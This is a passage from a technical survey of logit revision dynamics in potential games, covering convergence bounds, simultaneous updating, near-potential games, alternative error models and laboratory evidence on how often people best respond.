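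For a general network they use the cutwidth $\chi$. Arrange the agents in a line and count the links that cross each gap between consecutive agents. The cutwidth is the largest of these counts, in the arrangement that makes it smallest. If agents switch in this order, at most $\chi$ links separate those who have switched from those who have not. The mixing time is therefore at most a polynomial in $N$ and $1/\eta$ times

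$$\exp\left(\frac{\chi\,(\delta_0 + \delta_1)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ are the gains per link from matching a neighbour who plays each strategy. A ring has cutwidth 2, and a square grid has about $\sqrt N$. When everyone is linked to everyone, it is about $N^2/4$.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, instead bound the time until the population first reaches the equilibrium with the highest potential. This time also depends on how the network can be cut. It is long for highly connected networks and short for networks that resemble low-dimensional grids. In epidemics, by contrast, long-range links are commonly thought to speed up the spread. A person can catch a disease from one contact, but an agent in a coordination game benefits from switching only once enough of its neighbours have, and long-range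 links connect it to more agents who have not.

Convergence can also be fast without local interaction. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed that a better technology spreads quickly on any network if its advantage is large enough and choices are noisy enough. Under those conditions, a typical agent no longer tends to stay with the old convention, just as the Stag peak disappears above $\eta \approx 0.32$.

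### Finite-time guarantees

Engineers who use logit revision to coordinate robots or traffic want to know how many rounds will bring the potential close to its maximum. They face a trade-off, since lower noise improves the stationary distribution but slows convergence to it. Maddux and colleagues prove a bound that covers both effects in potential games with named players. They assume that each player has at least four strategies and that the potential lies between 0 and 1. With $n$ strategies each and sufficiently low noise, the expected potential is within $\epsilon$ of its maximum after

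$$\frac{25N^2n^5}{16\pi^2}\,e^{4/\eta}\Bigl(\log\log n^N + \log\frac1\eta + 2\log\frac4\epsilon\Bigr)$$

revisions. The noise must be low enough for the stationary distribution to lose at most $\epsilon/2$, and the remaining $\epsilon/2$ allows for the distance from that distribution. The required value of $1/\eta$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the time is exponential in $N$. Maddux and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in general, because maximising an arbitrary potential is NP-hard.

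With ten players, four strategies each, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a single best profile with a gap of 0.1 to the next best, the condition requires $1/\eta$ to be about 175, and the bound exceeds $10^{300}$ revisions. Auletta and colleagues proved an older bound for all potential games, which does not need four strategies and contains $e^{1/\eta}$ instead of $e^{4/\eta}$. Using it in the second step reduces the guarantee to about $10^{80}$ revisions. Checking all of the roughly one million profiles would still be far quicker. The guarantee shows how the time depends on $\epsilon$, but it is not an estimate of how long a typical game takes.

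When players are interchangeable, Maddux and colleagues' bound becomes polynomial in $N$ for a fixed number of strategies and a fixed gap. They also report that Shah and Shin's earlier bound, for potentials with bounded slope, is linear in $N$ but exponential in $n$ and $1/\epsilon$. Under Shah and Shin's adjusted revision rates, noise grows with the population, so the barriers stay the same height relative to the noise.

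Convergence can also be slow without noisy choice. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) studies players who respond to their strategies' accumulated past payoffs, with a penalty that keeps their choices mixed. These players can take exponentially long to approach an equilibrium, even when only moderate precision is required, because new payoffs have to outweigh a long record of past ones. The result does not apply to logit revision, in which agents respond only to current behaviour and convergence is slow because enough mistakes have to occur together.

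## What survives when the assumptions are relaxed?

The proof of the stationary distribution formula assumes that agents revise one at a time, share one noise level, know the payoff each strategy would give, and play a game with an exact potential. The formula still holds under some departures from these assumptions, while under others it fails but a weaker prediction remains, usually about which states keep positive probability in the limit as noise vanishes.

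### Unequal revision rates

If some agents revise more often than others, the stationary distribution over strategy profiles is still proportional to $\exp(V(s)/\eta)$, as Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) point out in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*. Agent $p$'s revision rate multiplies the probabilities of each of $p$'s switches and of the reverse switch, so it cancels from detailed balance. The probabilities of the population states don't change either, because each is a sum of profile probabilities.

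Revision rates that depend on the agent's current strategy do not cancel. If players of strategy $i$ revise at rate $r_i$, the probability of a switch from $i$ to $j$ is multiplied by $r_i$ and that of the reverse switch by $r_j$. The population then behaves as if $-\eta\log r_i$ were added to the payoff of strategy $i$. In the earlier example with four hunters and $\eta = 1$, if hunters revise half as often while they hunt stag, the share of time at all-Hare falls from 46 to 14 per cent and the share at all-Stag rises from 6 to 31 per cent.

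### Two hunters who revise together

When two hunters play the Stag Hunt and both revise simultaneously in every round, hunter 1's choice depends only on hunter 2's choice in the previous round, which depended on hunter 1's choice the round before that. The history therefore splits into two interleaved sequences that never affect each other. Within each sequence the hunters take turns, and each choice is a draw from the correct conditional distribution, as in Gibbs sampling. In the long run, each hunter therefore hunts stag as often as under one-at-a-time revision, but the two choices made in the same round are independent because they belong to different sequences.

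| Outcome | One at a time, η = 1 | Together, η = 1 | One at a time, η = 0.25 | Together, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 61.0% | 48.0% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| One of each | 16.5% | 42.6% | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| Both hunt stag | 22.5% | 9.4% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

When the hunters choose differently, each responds to the other's last choice, so they usually swap strategies and can keep swapping for many rounds.

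When the hunters revise together instead of one at a time, All-Hare is still selected as noise vanishes. But if stag pays 4 instead of 3, the two conventions have equal potential and each hunter picks Stag half the time. Hunters who revise together then fail to coordinate in half of all rounds at every noise level, whereas with one-at-a-time revision, miscoordination disappears as noise vanishes.

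### When is simultaneous revision reversible?

Auletta and colleagues prove in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* that the process with everyone revising at once is reversible if and only if the game is a local interaction game. In such a game the players sit on a network, each link carries a two-player potential game, and a player's payoff is the sum over its links. With $N$ players, the stationary distribution is proportional to

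$$\exp\left(-\frac{(N-2)V(s)}{\eta}\right)\sum_{t}\exp\left(\frac1\eta\sum_p V(t_p, s_{-p})\right),$$

where $t$ runs over all profiles and $V(t_p, s_{-p})$ is the potential after player $p$ alone switches to $t_p$. With two players the first factor is one and the sum splits into a product, which gives the independent choices in the table.

To see why links between pairs matter, write $\Psi(s,t) = \sum_p V(t_p, s_{-p})$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $t$ is $\exp(\Psi(s,t)/\eta)$ divided by a term that depends only on $s$. If $V$ depends only on players 1 and 2, the other $N-2$ players each contribute $V(s)$ to $\Psi(s,t)$. Players 1 and 2 contribute $V(t_1,s_2) + V(s_1,t_2)$, which stays the same when $s$ and $t$ trade places. Therefore

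$$\Psi(s,t) - \Psi(t,s) = (N-2)\bigl(V(s) - V(t)\bigr),$$

and these differences cancel around any closed path, as Kolmogorov's criterion requires. Sums of such potentials inherit the property. Auletta and colleagues also prove the converse, that any potential with this property is a sum over pairs.

The Stag Hunt with random matching and congestion games in which delay rises linearly with traffic both qualify. Congestion games in which delay curves upwards generally do not, because a third driver changes how much the first two slow each other down.

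On a bipartite network, where players fall into two groups with no links inside either group, the long-run average number of stag hunters is the same whether agents revise one at a time or all together. Square grids and rings with an even number of agents are bipartite. The interleaving argument for the two hunters applies to the two groups, and the result holds for any quantity that adds up a separate contribution from each player. On other networks, Auletta and colleagues bound the difference in terms of the noise level and how far the network is from bipartite.

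### Which states does simultaneous revision select?

When the network is not bipartite, simultaneous revision can select the states with the lowest potential. Suppose three shops each stock one of two products and earn 1 for every rival that stocks the other one. The potential is the number of pairs that differ, which is 2 when the shops split two to one and 0 when all three stock the same product. Under one-at-a-time revision, the shops are almost always split at low noise. If they revise together at low noise, three shops with the same product almost always all switch, because each expects to gain, and so they match again. From a split, the lone shop keeps its product and the other two are indifferent, so all three end up the same with probability one quarter. At $\eta = 0.5$, they all stock the same product 83 per cent of the time under simultaneous revision, compared with 0.6 per cent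 under one-at-a-time revision. As noise vanishes, the probability that they all match under simultaneous revision tends to one.

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterise the stochastically stable profiles for any rule about who revises when. They assign a cost, which they call waste, to each transition. If the set of players $J$ revises and the profile goes from $s$ to $s'$, the waste is

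$$\sum_{p\in J}\Bigl[\max_a u_p(a, s_{-p}) - u_p(s'_p, s_{-p})\Bigr],$$

the total payoff that the revising players give up compared with their best replies to $s$. A tree rooted at a profile is a set of transitions, one out of every other profile, that together lead to the root. The stochastically stable profiles are the roots of the trees with the least total waste. If the shops sometimes revise alone and sometimes together, they can get between any two of the eight profiles without waste, so all eight are stable.

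Much of the trouble comes from payoff ties. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, assume that every player has some chance of revising alone, and that from every profile a sequence of single best replies leads to a strict Nash equilibrium. They prove that only strict equilibria are then stochastically stable, however often players also revise together. The proof starts with a minimum-waste tree rooted at a profile that is not a strict equilibrium. Adding the zero-waste best replies that lead from this root to a strict equilibrium, and deleting the transitions they replace, gives a tree rooted at that equilibrium. One of the deleted transitions led out of the strict equilibrium and so had positive waste. The new tree therefore has less total waste, so the old root cannot be stochastically stable.

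A potential game satisfies their condition if all its pure equilibria are strict. Their 2010 paper claimed convergence to equilibrium for a wider class of games, and their later paper corrects that claim with an example from Coucheney and colleagues. In the example, two players each get 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. When both choose A, each is indifferent between A and B, so they may both switch to B at once. If they always revise together, they both choose B in one round out of nine as noise vanishes, although either could gain by switching alone.

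Strictness ensures that the population ends up at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest potential. In *Robust stochastic stability*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2014) show that in symmetric two-strategy games where a strategy becomes more attractive as others adopt it, such as the Stag Hunt, the potential maximisers stay stochastically stable whatever the timing of revisions. Other states can also be stochastically stable, as in the case where stag's payoff is 4.

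Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, look for versions of logit revision with simultaneous updates in which only potential maximisers are stable. This holds if joint revisions become rare quickly enough as noise falls. Suppose each agent revises in a round with probability $e^{-m/\eta}$, independently of the others. Two agents revising together are then less likely than one revising alone by a further factor of $e^{-m/\eta}$, which has the same effect as adding $m$ to the waste of the joint revision. If $m$ is large enough, the minimum-waste trees contain only single revisions, so only potential maximisers are stable. The drawback is that no agent revises in most rounds when noise is low.

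### Limits on which strategies an agent can reach

A robot may be able to move only to a neighbouring position. *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010) shows that such limits can change the long-run prediction. Two players receive the same payoff, given in this table, and the column player can move only one column at a time.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
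| **Down** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The potential is highest at Down–Left. Without the limit, the population can move there from Up–Right if the column player switches directly to Left, with a waste of 9, and the row player then switches to Down. Moving back has a waste of 10, so Down–Left is stochastically stable. With the limit, the column player has to pass through Middle. It gives up 9 by moving to Middle and another 9 by continuing to Left instead of returning to Right. The total waste of moving from Up–Right to Down–Left is now 18, while that of moving back is still 10, so Up–Right becomes stochastically stable.

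Marden and Shamma restore the original selection by having agents compare only two strategies, their current one and a randomly drawn alternative within reach. Moving from Middle to Left then wastes nothing, because both strategies have a payoff of 0, and the total waste along the path is 9 again. According to Shamma's slides, this rule has no known stationary distribution. However, an explicit one exists if every permitted move is reversible and the agent draws uniformly from the strategies within reach. Detailed balance then holds with each profile's weight equal to $\exp(V(s)/\eta)$ times the product, over players, of the number of strategies each has within reach.

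### Different noise levels and weighted potentials

Suppose each player $p$ has its own noise level $\eta_p$. The logit rule depends on payoffs only through $u_p/\eta_p$, so the process is the same as if each player $p$ had noise level 1 and payoffs $u_p/\eta_p$. By the theorem and its converse, one-at-a-time revision is reversible exactly when these rescaled payoffs have an exact potential $\Phi$. The stationary distribution is then proportional to $e^{\Phi(s)}$.

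When players have different noise levels, an exact potential for the original payoffs no longer guarantees reversibility. Suppose one of the two hunters is careful, with noise level 0.5, and the other is noisy, with noise level 1. In one cycle, the careful hunter switches to Stag, the noisy one follows, the careful one goes back to Hare, and the noisy one follows again. The careful hunter's gains are −2 and −1, which total −6 after dividing by 0.5. The noisy hunter's gains are 1 and 2, which still total 3. The sum is −3, so this cycle is only $e^{-3}$ times (about a twentieth) as likely as its reverse, in which the noisy hunter leads and the careful one follows. In general, a game with an exact potential stays reversible only if any two players who affect each other's gains have the same noise level.

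As with the commuters earlier, a weighted potential gives the formula when each player's noise level is proportional to its weight, because dividing gains by noise then removes the weights. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's 2010 paper shows that at a common noise level even the selection of potential maximisers can fail. A coordination game with unequal stakes is enough to see this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
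| **A** | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

With weights 3 for the row player and 12 for the column player, this game has a weighted potential of 0 at (A, A) and −1/6 at (B, B), so (A, A) is the maximiser. But the row player loses only 1 by leaving (A, A), and the column player then follows. The column player's large stake in (A, A) does not make the row player less likely to leave by mistake. At (B, B), either player loses 2 by leaving. The convention at (A, A) is therefore easier to upset, and at $\eta = 0.25$ the players spend 96 per cent of the time at (B, B).

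An ordinal potential guarantees even less, because it gives only the sign of each gain. A generalised ordinal potential must rise with every profitable switch, but it can rise, fall or stay the same when a player is indifferent. In games with only this kind of potential, logit revision may not even select an equilibrium.

### Local potentials

If the aim is only to identify the stable state, inequalities can replace the exact condition. Suppose each player's strategies are ordered and one profile is the target. In its simplest form, a local potential is a function $v$ that is highest at the target and rises by no more than the player's own gain whenever a player moves one step towards their target strategy. Stephen Morris and Takashi Ui introduced a more general, weighted form in 2005.

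Okada and Tercieux (2012), in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, prove that the target is stochastically stable under logit revision if either the payoffs or the local potential is supermodular, meaning that a higher strategy becomes more attractive when others choose higher ones. Their proof compares the Markov process for the actual game with the one for a game with potential $v$. Players in the actual game have at least as strong an incentive to move towards the target. Supermodularity ensures that one player's move towards the target never weakens the others' incentive, so the actual process stays at least as close to the target as the process for $v$.

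Suppose half the hunters get 2 from hare and 3 from a shared stag, and the other half get 2.5 and 3.4. A partner's switch between Hare and Stag changes the two types' incentives by different amounts, so the game has no exact potential. But every hunter gains at least as much by switching to Hare as in the ordinary Stag Hunt. That game's potential is therefore a local potential with all-Hare as its target, and all-Hare remains stochastically stable.

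Okada and Tercieux also give an example in which the result fails without supermodularity. They obtain stability for weighted local potentials in games with two players and two strategies by replacing logit revision with a "relative" version.

### Games close to a potential game

Most games have no potential of any kind, but some are close to a game that has one. Candogan and colleagues define the distance between two games as the largest difference between them in what a player gains from the same switch of strategy. Finding the nearest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

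Cycles give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest potential game. In a potential game the gains around any cycle add up to zero, so if the gains around a cycle average $g$ in the original game, at least one of them has to change by $g$ or more. In Matching Pennies all four gains are 2, so the distance is at least 2, and a game in which all payoffs are equal is exactly that far away.

Suppose a game is at distance $\delta$ from a potential game with potential $\phi$. Each logit transition probability then differs between the two games by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\eta}$. Candogan and colleagues deduce that, with $h$ strategy profiles,

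$$\left|\mu(s) - \frac{e^{\phi(s)/\eta}}{\sum_{t} e^{\phi(t)/\eta}}\right| \;\le\; \frac{e^{2\delta(h-1)/\eta} - 1}{e^{2\delta(h-1)/\eta} + 1} \;\le\; \frac{\delta(h-1)}{\eta}.$$

The formula becomes accurate as $\delta$ goes to zero at a fixed noise level, but if $\delta$ is fixed and the noise vanishes, the bound approaches one and gives no information. With little noise, players react to tiny payoff differences, and a small change in payoffs can turn a stable equilibrium into an endless cycle of best responses. Even then, Candogan and colleagues show that the stochastically stable profiles have potential within $4\delta(h-1)$ of the maximum, and that no player can gain more than $4\delta h$ by deviating from them.

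These guarantees are weak in all but small games because there are so many profiles. Ten agents with three strategies each have 59,049 profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, the same theorem about Markov processes applies directly to the 66 population states. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\eta = 1$, the error in any state's probability is then at most 0.065.

The true error may be much smaller than the bound. In Matching Pennies, each of the four profiles has stationary probability one quarter by symmetry, the same as in the nearest potential game, even though the players move around the cycle almost entirely in one direction when noise is low.

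### The tree formula

The factor $h-1$ in the bound comes from a formula that gives the stationary distribution of any irreducible process on finitely many states, reversible or not. For each state $x$, add up over all trees rooted at $x$ the product of the tree's transition probabilities:

$$w_x = \sum_{T \text{ rooted at } x}\ \prod_{(y \to z) \in T} P_{yz}, \qquad \mu_x = \frac{w_x}{\sum_y w_y}.$$

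Every tree has $h-1$ transitions, so if each transition probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\eta}$, each $w_x$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{2(h-1)\delta/\eta}$.

To prove this, we take a tree rooted at $x$ and add one transition out of $x$. In the resulting diagram, every state has one transition out and the only loop passes through $x$. We get the same kind of diagram if we take a tree rooted at another state $y$ and add the transition from $y$ to $x$. Each method produces every such diagram exactly once, so the total flow out of $x$ under the weights $w$ equals the total flow in, which is the condition for a stationary distribution.

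The formula is seldom practical at positive noise. If all transitions are possible, ten states already have 100 million trees for each root. When noise is low, however, a transition with waste $c$ has probability of order $e^{-c/\eta}$, so the cheapest tree for each root dominates its sum. Write $R(x)$ for the total waste of that tree. Then

$$\eta \log \mu_x \;\to\; \min_y R(y) - R(x).$$

In a potential game with one-at-a-time revision, this recovers the potential. If two profiles $y$ and $z$ differ only in one player's strategy, that player's best available payoff is the same at both, so the waste of going from $y$ to $z$ minus the waste of going back is $V(y) - V(z)$. Moving the root of a tree from $x$ to $y$ reverses the path between them, which changes the total waste by $V(x) - V(y)$, whatever the path. Without a potential, the change depends on the path, and we have to find the one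 with the least waste.

### Least-cost paths with three strategies

In a large population, finding the cheapest path on the grid of states is a big computation. Sandholm and Staudigl take noise to zero first and then let the population grow, which replaces the grid with continuous paths. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014), in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, II*, give the cost of a path $\phi$ under logit choice as

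$$c(\phi) = \int_0^T \sum_j \bigl[\dot\phi_j\bigr]_+ \Bigl(\max_i F_i(\phi_t) - F_j(\phi_t)\Bigr)\, dt.$$

The integrand is the rate at which strategy $j$'s share grows, multiplied by the difference between the best strategy's payoff and $j$'s payoff. Shares that shrink contribute nothing.

They solve the problem completely for a class of coordination games with three strategies. All three uniform states are strict equilibria, there is an equilibrium in which all three strategies are in use, and each additional player of a strategy makes it more attractive relative to both others. The cheapest exit from a convention, which involves only one new strategy, follows an edge of the triangle of states. If $a$ is the payoff an agent loses by switching from $i$ to $j$ when everyone plays $i$, and $b$ is the loss from the opposite switch when everyone plays $j$, the exit along that edge costs

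$$\frac{a^2}{2(a+b)}.$$

For Hare and Stag, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, which gives the barrier of $\tfrac23$ found earlier.

Consider the payoff matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sides of the three-strategy equation for a potential differ by 5. Sandholm and Staudigl call this difference the skew. All three conventions give a payoff of 6. The lowest-resistance exit from convention 1 leads to convention 2, with resistance 1.14. The lowest-resistance exit from 2 leads to 3, and the one from 3 leads to 1, each with resistance 0.8. These exits form a loop, and deleting the exit from any one convention leaves the lowest-resistance tree rooted there. Convention 1 is stable because its exit has the highest resistance. In a large population with little noise, each of the other conventions is about $e^{-0.34N/\eta}$ times as likely as convention 1.

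Here the population tends to go from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and rarely the other way. Such a loop cannot occur in a potential game, because the three transition resistances have the same sum in either direction.

The tree calculation may require the cost of moving from one particular convention to another, not just the minimum cost of leaving a convention. Sandholm and Staudigl propose a cost for each starting state and verify it with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which the minimum cost must satisfy almost everywhere. With a potential, the direct path along the edge between two conventions is always a minimum-cost path. With skew, the minimum-cost path may start along a different edge, turn inward, and pass through the equilibrium in which all three strategies are used.

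### Agents with limited information

Agents may not know the payoffs of strategies they are not using. Marden and Shamma also study a rule for agents who observe only their own payoffs. Each agent has a baseline strategy and remembers its payoff. Occasionally the agent tries another strategy at random, then keeps either the new one or the baseline with logit probabilities based on the two observed payoffs. Shamma reports in slides that only potential maximisers are stochastically stable under this rule. Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018) develop a variant that combines simultaneous updates with limited information and still has long-run guarantees.

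In other cases agents know the payoff rule but not how many people play each strategy. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies a large population in which each revising agent observes $k$ random opponents, treats their choices as the population state, and applies the logit rule. For fixed noise and large $k$, the resulting equilibria are approximately the logit equilibria of a game with distorted payoffs,

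$$F_i(x) + \frac{1}{2k\eta}\,\sigma_i^2(x) + \frac{1}{2k}\,\kappa_i(x).$$

Here $\sigma_i^2/k$ is the variance of the inferred payoff to strategy $i$ relative to the logit-weighted average payoff. This variance premium arises because the logit rule is exponential, so overestimating a strategy's payoff raises its weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The last term, a curvature premium, is zero when payoffs are linear in the state and otherwise reflects the difference between the average payoff over many samples and the payoff at the average sample.

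In the Stag Hunt, the variance premium favours whichever strategy fewer agents choose. At $\eta = 1$ with ten observations per agent, it raises the equilibrium share of stag hunters from 19.6 to 20.9 per cent.

Small samples can have much larger effects. Osawa proves that a two-strategy coordination game has a unique equilibrium at every noise level if one strategy is a best reply whenever at least one of the $k$ observed opponents plays it. As noise vanishes, that equilibrium approaches the state where everyone plays this strategy. Hare meets the condition for samples of up to three, because it is a best reply when at least a third of the population hunts hare. At $\eta = 0.25$, a fully informed population stays with Stag for a very long time. If agents see only three others, there is no Stag peak, and a population of stag hunters soon drifts to Hare.

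With two strategies, the finite-population process with sampling is still reversible, because its states lie on a line. With three or more, the game with payoffs distorted by sampling generally has no potential. One example is pure coordination among three strategies, where each strategy's payoff is its share of the population. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and $\eta = 0.25$, the sum in the three-strategy test for a potential is zero for the original payoffs but about $-0.4/k$ for the distorted ones, where $k$ is the sample size. The violation shrinks as $k$ grows, so at fixed noise the distorted game approaches a potential game.

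## Does the prediction depend on logit errors, and do people make them?

The formula for the stationary distribution depends on the exponential form of the logit rule. Predicting which state a population favours in the long run requires weaker assumptions, so other models of error may give the same prediction. Game theorists have mostly compared logit with two alternatives. Under best response with mutations, used by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, an agent errs with a small fixed probability, regardless of how much payoff the error loses. Under the probit rule, an agent picks the strategy with the highest payoff after random shocks are added, as in the derivation of logit from payoff shocks, but the shocks are normally distributed.

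### The cost of an error

Sandholm compares these rules by how quickly errors disappear as noise vanishes. Let $p_\eta(d)$ be the probability that a revising agent picks a strategy that pays $d$ less than the best one. The cost of this error is

$$\kappa(d) = -\lim_{\eta \to 0} \eta \log p_\eta(d),$$

so at low noise the error has a probability of roughly $e^{-\kappa(d)/\eta}$. With two strategies, the three costs are as follows.

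- **Mutations.** Write the error probability as $e^{-1/\eta}$. Then $-\eta \log p_\eta(d) = 1$, so every error costs 1.
- **Logit.** The error probability is $e^{-d/\eta}/(1 + e^{-d/\eta})$. Therefore $-\eta\log p_\eta(d) = d + \eta\log(1 + e^{-d/\eta})$, which tends to $d$. The cost is the payoff loss itself.
- **Probit.** If each shock has variance $\eta$, the difference between two shocks has variance $2\eta$. The agent errs when this difference exceeds $d$, which is $d/\sqrt{2\eta}$ standard deviations. The chance that a normal variable exceeds $z$ standard deviations is $e^{-z^2/2}$ times a factor that changes much more slowly, so the cost is $d^2/4$.

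| Rule | Loses 1, η = 0.25 | Loses 2, η = 0.25 | Loses 1, η = 0.1 | Loses 2, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| Logit | 1.8% | 0.034% | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| Probit | 7.9% | 0.23% | 1.3% | 0.0004% |

The noise level means something different under each rule, so the useful comparison is between small and large losses within a row. Doubling the loss leaves the resistance of a mutation unchanged, doubles that of a logit error and quadruples that of a probit error.

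### A potential for each rule

In a two-strategy game, each of these costs leads to a function that does the work of the potential. Let $x$ be the share of agents playing strategy 1. When strategy 1 is ahead by $d$, revising agents almost always choose it, and they choose strategy 0 with probability of about $e^{-\kappa(d)/\eta}$. By detailed balance, a step towards strategy 1 then multiplies the state's probability by about $e^{\kappa(d)/\eta}$. When strategy 1 is behind by $d$, the same step divides it by that factor. Let $\tilde\kappa(d)$ be $\kappa(d)$ for positive $d$ and $-\kappa(-d)$ for negative $d$. Adding up the exponents along the path from 0 to $x$ gives $N/\eta$ times

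$$I(x) = \int_0^x \tilde\kappa\bigl(F_1(y) - F_0(y)\bigr)\,dy.$$

The multinomial weight also affects these ratios, but its effect disappears as the noise goes to zero. $I$ is an ordinal potential, and the population concentrates on the maximisers of $I$ whether the small-noise limit or the large-population limit is taken first.

For logit, $I$ is the ordinary potential $f$. For mutations, it is the length of the part of $[0,x]$ where strategy 1 is better, minus the length of the part where strategy 0 is better. For probit, it is a quarter of the integral of the squared payoff difference, with a minus sign where strategy 0 is better. Sandholm compares leaving a convention to swimming upstream. With mutations the current is equally strong everywhere, so only distance matters, while with logit it is stronger where the payoff difference is larger.

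### The nonlinear Stag Hunt

The rules can select different states when Hare has a payoff of 2 and Stag has a payoff of $sx^2$, where $x$ is the share of the population hunting stag. These would be the payoffs if each agent met two others and could catch a stag only if both of them hunted it too. Stag is better when $x$ exceeds $x^* = \sqrt{2/s}$. The function $I$ starts at zero, falls until $x^*$ and then rises, so all-Stag is selected if $I(1)$ is positive and all-Hare if it is negative.

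For logit,

$$I(1) = \int_0^1 (s y^2 - 2)\,dy = \frac{s}{3} - 2,$$

which changes sign at $s = 6$. For mutations, $I(1) = 1 - 2x^*$, which changes sign when the two strategies are each best in half of the states, at $s = 8$. For probit,

$$I(1) = \frac{s^2}{20} - \frac{s}{3} + 1 - \frac{16}{15}\sqrt{\frac{2}{s}},$$

which changes sign at about $s = 5.37$. Sandholm works out four cases.

| $s$ | $x^*$ | $I(1)$, mutations | $I(1)$, logit | $I(1)$, probit | Rules that select Stag |
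|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.632 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.09 | None |
| 5.75 | 0.590 | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.11 | Probit |
| 7 | 0.535 | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.55 | Probit and logit |
| 8.5 | 0.485 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.26 | All three |

At $s = 7$, Hare is better in slightly more than half of the states, but never by more than 2, whereas Stag is better by 5 when everyone hunts stag. A rule that counts only errors therefore favours Hare, but giving enough weight to the payoff lost switches the prediction to Stag. Probit gives large losses the most weight, so its prediction is the first to switch as $s$ rises.

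The disagreement does not require extremely low noise. Sandholm computes the stationary distributions for 100 agents at $s = 7$. If agents choose at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise best respond, nearly all the probability is on states with at least 88 hare hunters. Under logit with $\eta = 0.25$, nearly all of it is on the state where everyone hunts stag.

### When do all the rules agree?

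In the ordinary Stag Hunt, these rules all select the same strategy. Stag's payoff is $sx$, so its advantage over Hare is $s(x - x^*)$, with $x^* = 2/s$. At equal distances on either side of $x^*$, the payoff differences are equal and opposite, so their contributions to $I$ cancel for any cost function, leaving only the contribution from the rest of the longer side. The rules therefore select the strategy that is best in more than half of the states, which is the risk-dominant strategy when payoffs are linear. Hare is risk-dominant if $s < 4$, so mutations, probit and logit all select it in the running example.

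With nonlinear payoffs, having the larger region is not enough. Let $\bar G_i(a)$ be the fraction of states where strategy $i$ is better than the other strategy $j$ by more than $a$. Strategy $i$ is stochastically dominant if

$$\bar G_i(a) \ge \bar G_j(a) \quad \text{for all } a \ge 0.$$

Sandholm proves that, in a two-strategy coordination game, a uniform state maximises $I$ under every noisy best-response rule if and only if its strategy is stochastically dominant. His class of rules is broad, but the probability of a switch must depend only on the payoff difference, and a larger loss must never have a lower cost.

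In the proof, $I(1)$ equals the average cost of abandoning strategy 1 over the states where it is best, minus the same average for strategy 0. Both averages count the remaining states as zero. If strategy 1 is stochastically dominant, the first average is at least as large as the second for any nondecreasing cost function. If dominance fails at some $a$, we can choose a cost function that is tiny for losses up to $a$ and large beyond it, and strategy 0 is then selected.

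By this condition, Hare is stochastically dominant in the nonlinear Stag Hunt only up to $s = 4$, and Stag only from $s = 8$. At $s = 5$, the three standard rules all select Hare, but a rule whose cost grew with the fourth power of the loss would select Stag.

If agents imitate, the prediction can depend on the revision rule even when payoffs are linear. Sandholm considers a game in which strategy 0 always pays 2 and strategy 1 pays $1 + 2x$ when a share $x$ of agents play it, so each strategy is best in half of the states. Agents copy someone they meet at random, with one committed agent per strategy. If they copy with a probability proportional to the other person's payoff, a large population ends up mostly playing strategy 0. If the probability is proportional to 4 minus their own payoff, it ends up mostly playing strategy 1, which pays 3 when everyone plays it. The two rules have the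 same mean dynamic except for its speed, so an observer could not use the population's typical motion to tell which rule agents follow.

James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that a suitable model of errors can select any equilibrium. So a theory that uses errors to select an equilibrium predicts little without evidence about how people err.

### How often do people best respond?

Experimenters test the error rules by paying subjects to play a coordination game for many rounds. For each round, the experimenters work out each subject's best response to what the others did in the previous round, and count any other choice as an error.

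Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied 240 students in 12 sessions of 20, each lasting 200 rounds. All 20 students chose between two options, $a$ and $b$, at the same time, and each earned more when more of the others made the same choice. One group preferred coordination on $a$ and the other on $b$. Students learned only their own payoff and how many had picked each option. About 92 per cent of choices were best responses.

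Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, ran five sessions of 200 periods with 100 subjects in all. Each session paired subjects from one population of ten with subjects from another. A pair earned money only if both picked the same one of five contracts, and contracts that were better for one side were worse for the other. In each period a subject could change strategy with probability 0.9 in three sessions and 0.5 in two. Subjects knew their own payoffs but not the other side's. Again, more than 90 per cent of choices were best responses.

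The figure was 96 per cent in Mäs and Nax (2016), *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, where subjects played coordination games with their neighbours on a network. Lim and Neary note that these subjects knew neither the network nor the other participants' payoffs.

The design of the experiments may partly explain such high rates. Subjects saw little beyond the last round, and Lim and Neary gave them only ten seconds to decide in most rounds, so it was hard to do anything more elaborate than best respond. In another network experiment, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) found in *Coordination on Networks* that subjects did not follow a pure best-response rule. Their simulations matched the laboratory results only after they added the rule subjects actually used.

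### Do errors become rarer as the loss grows?

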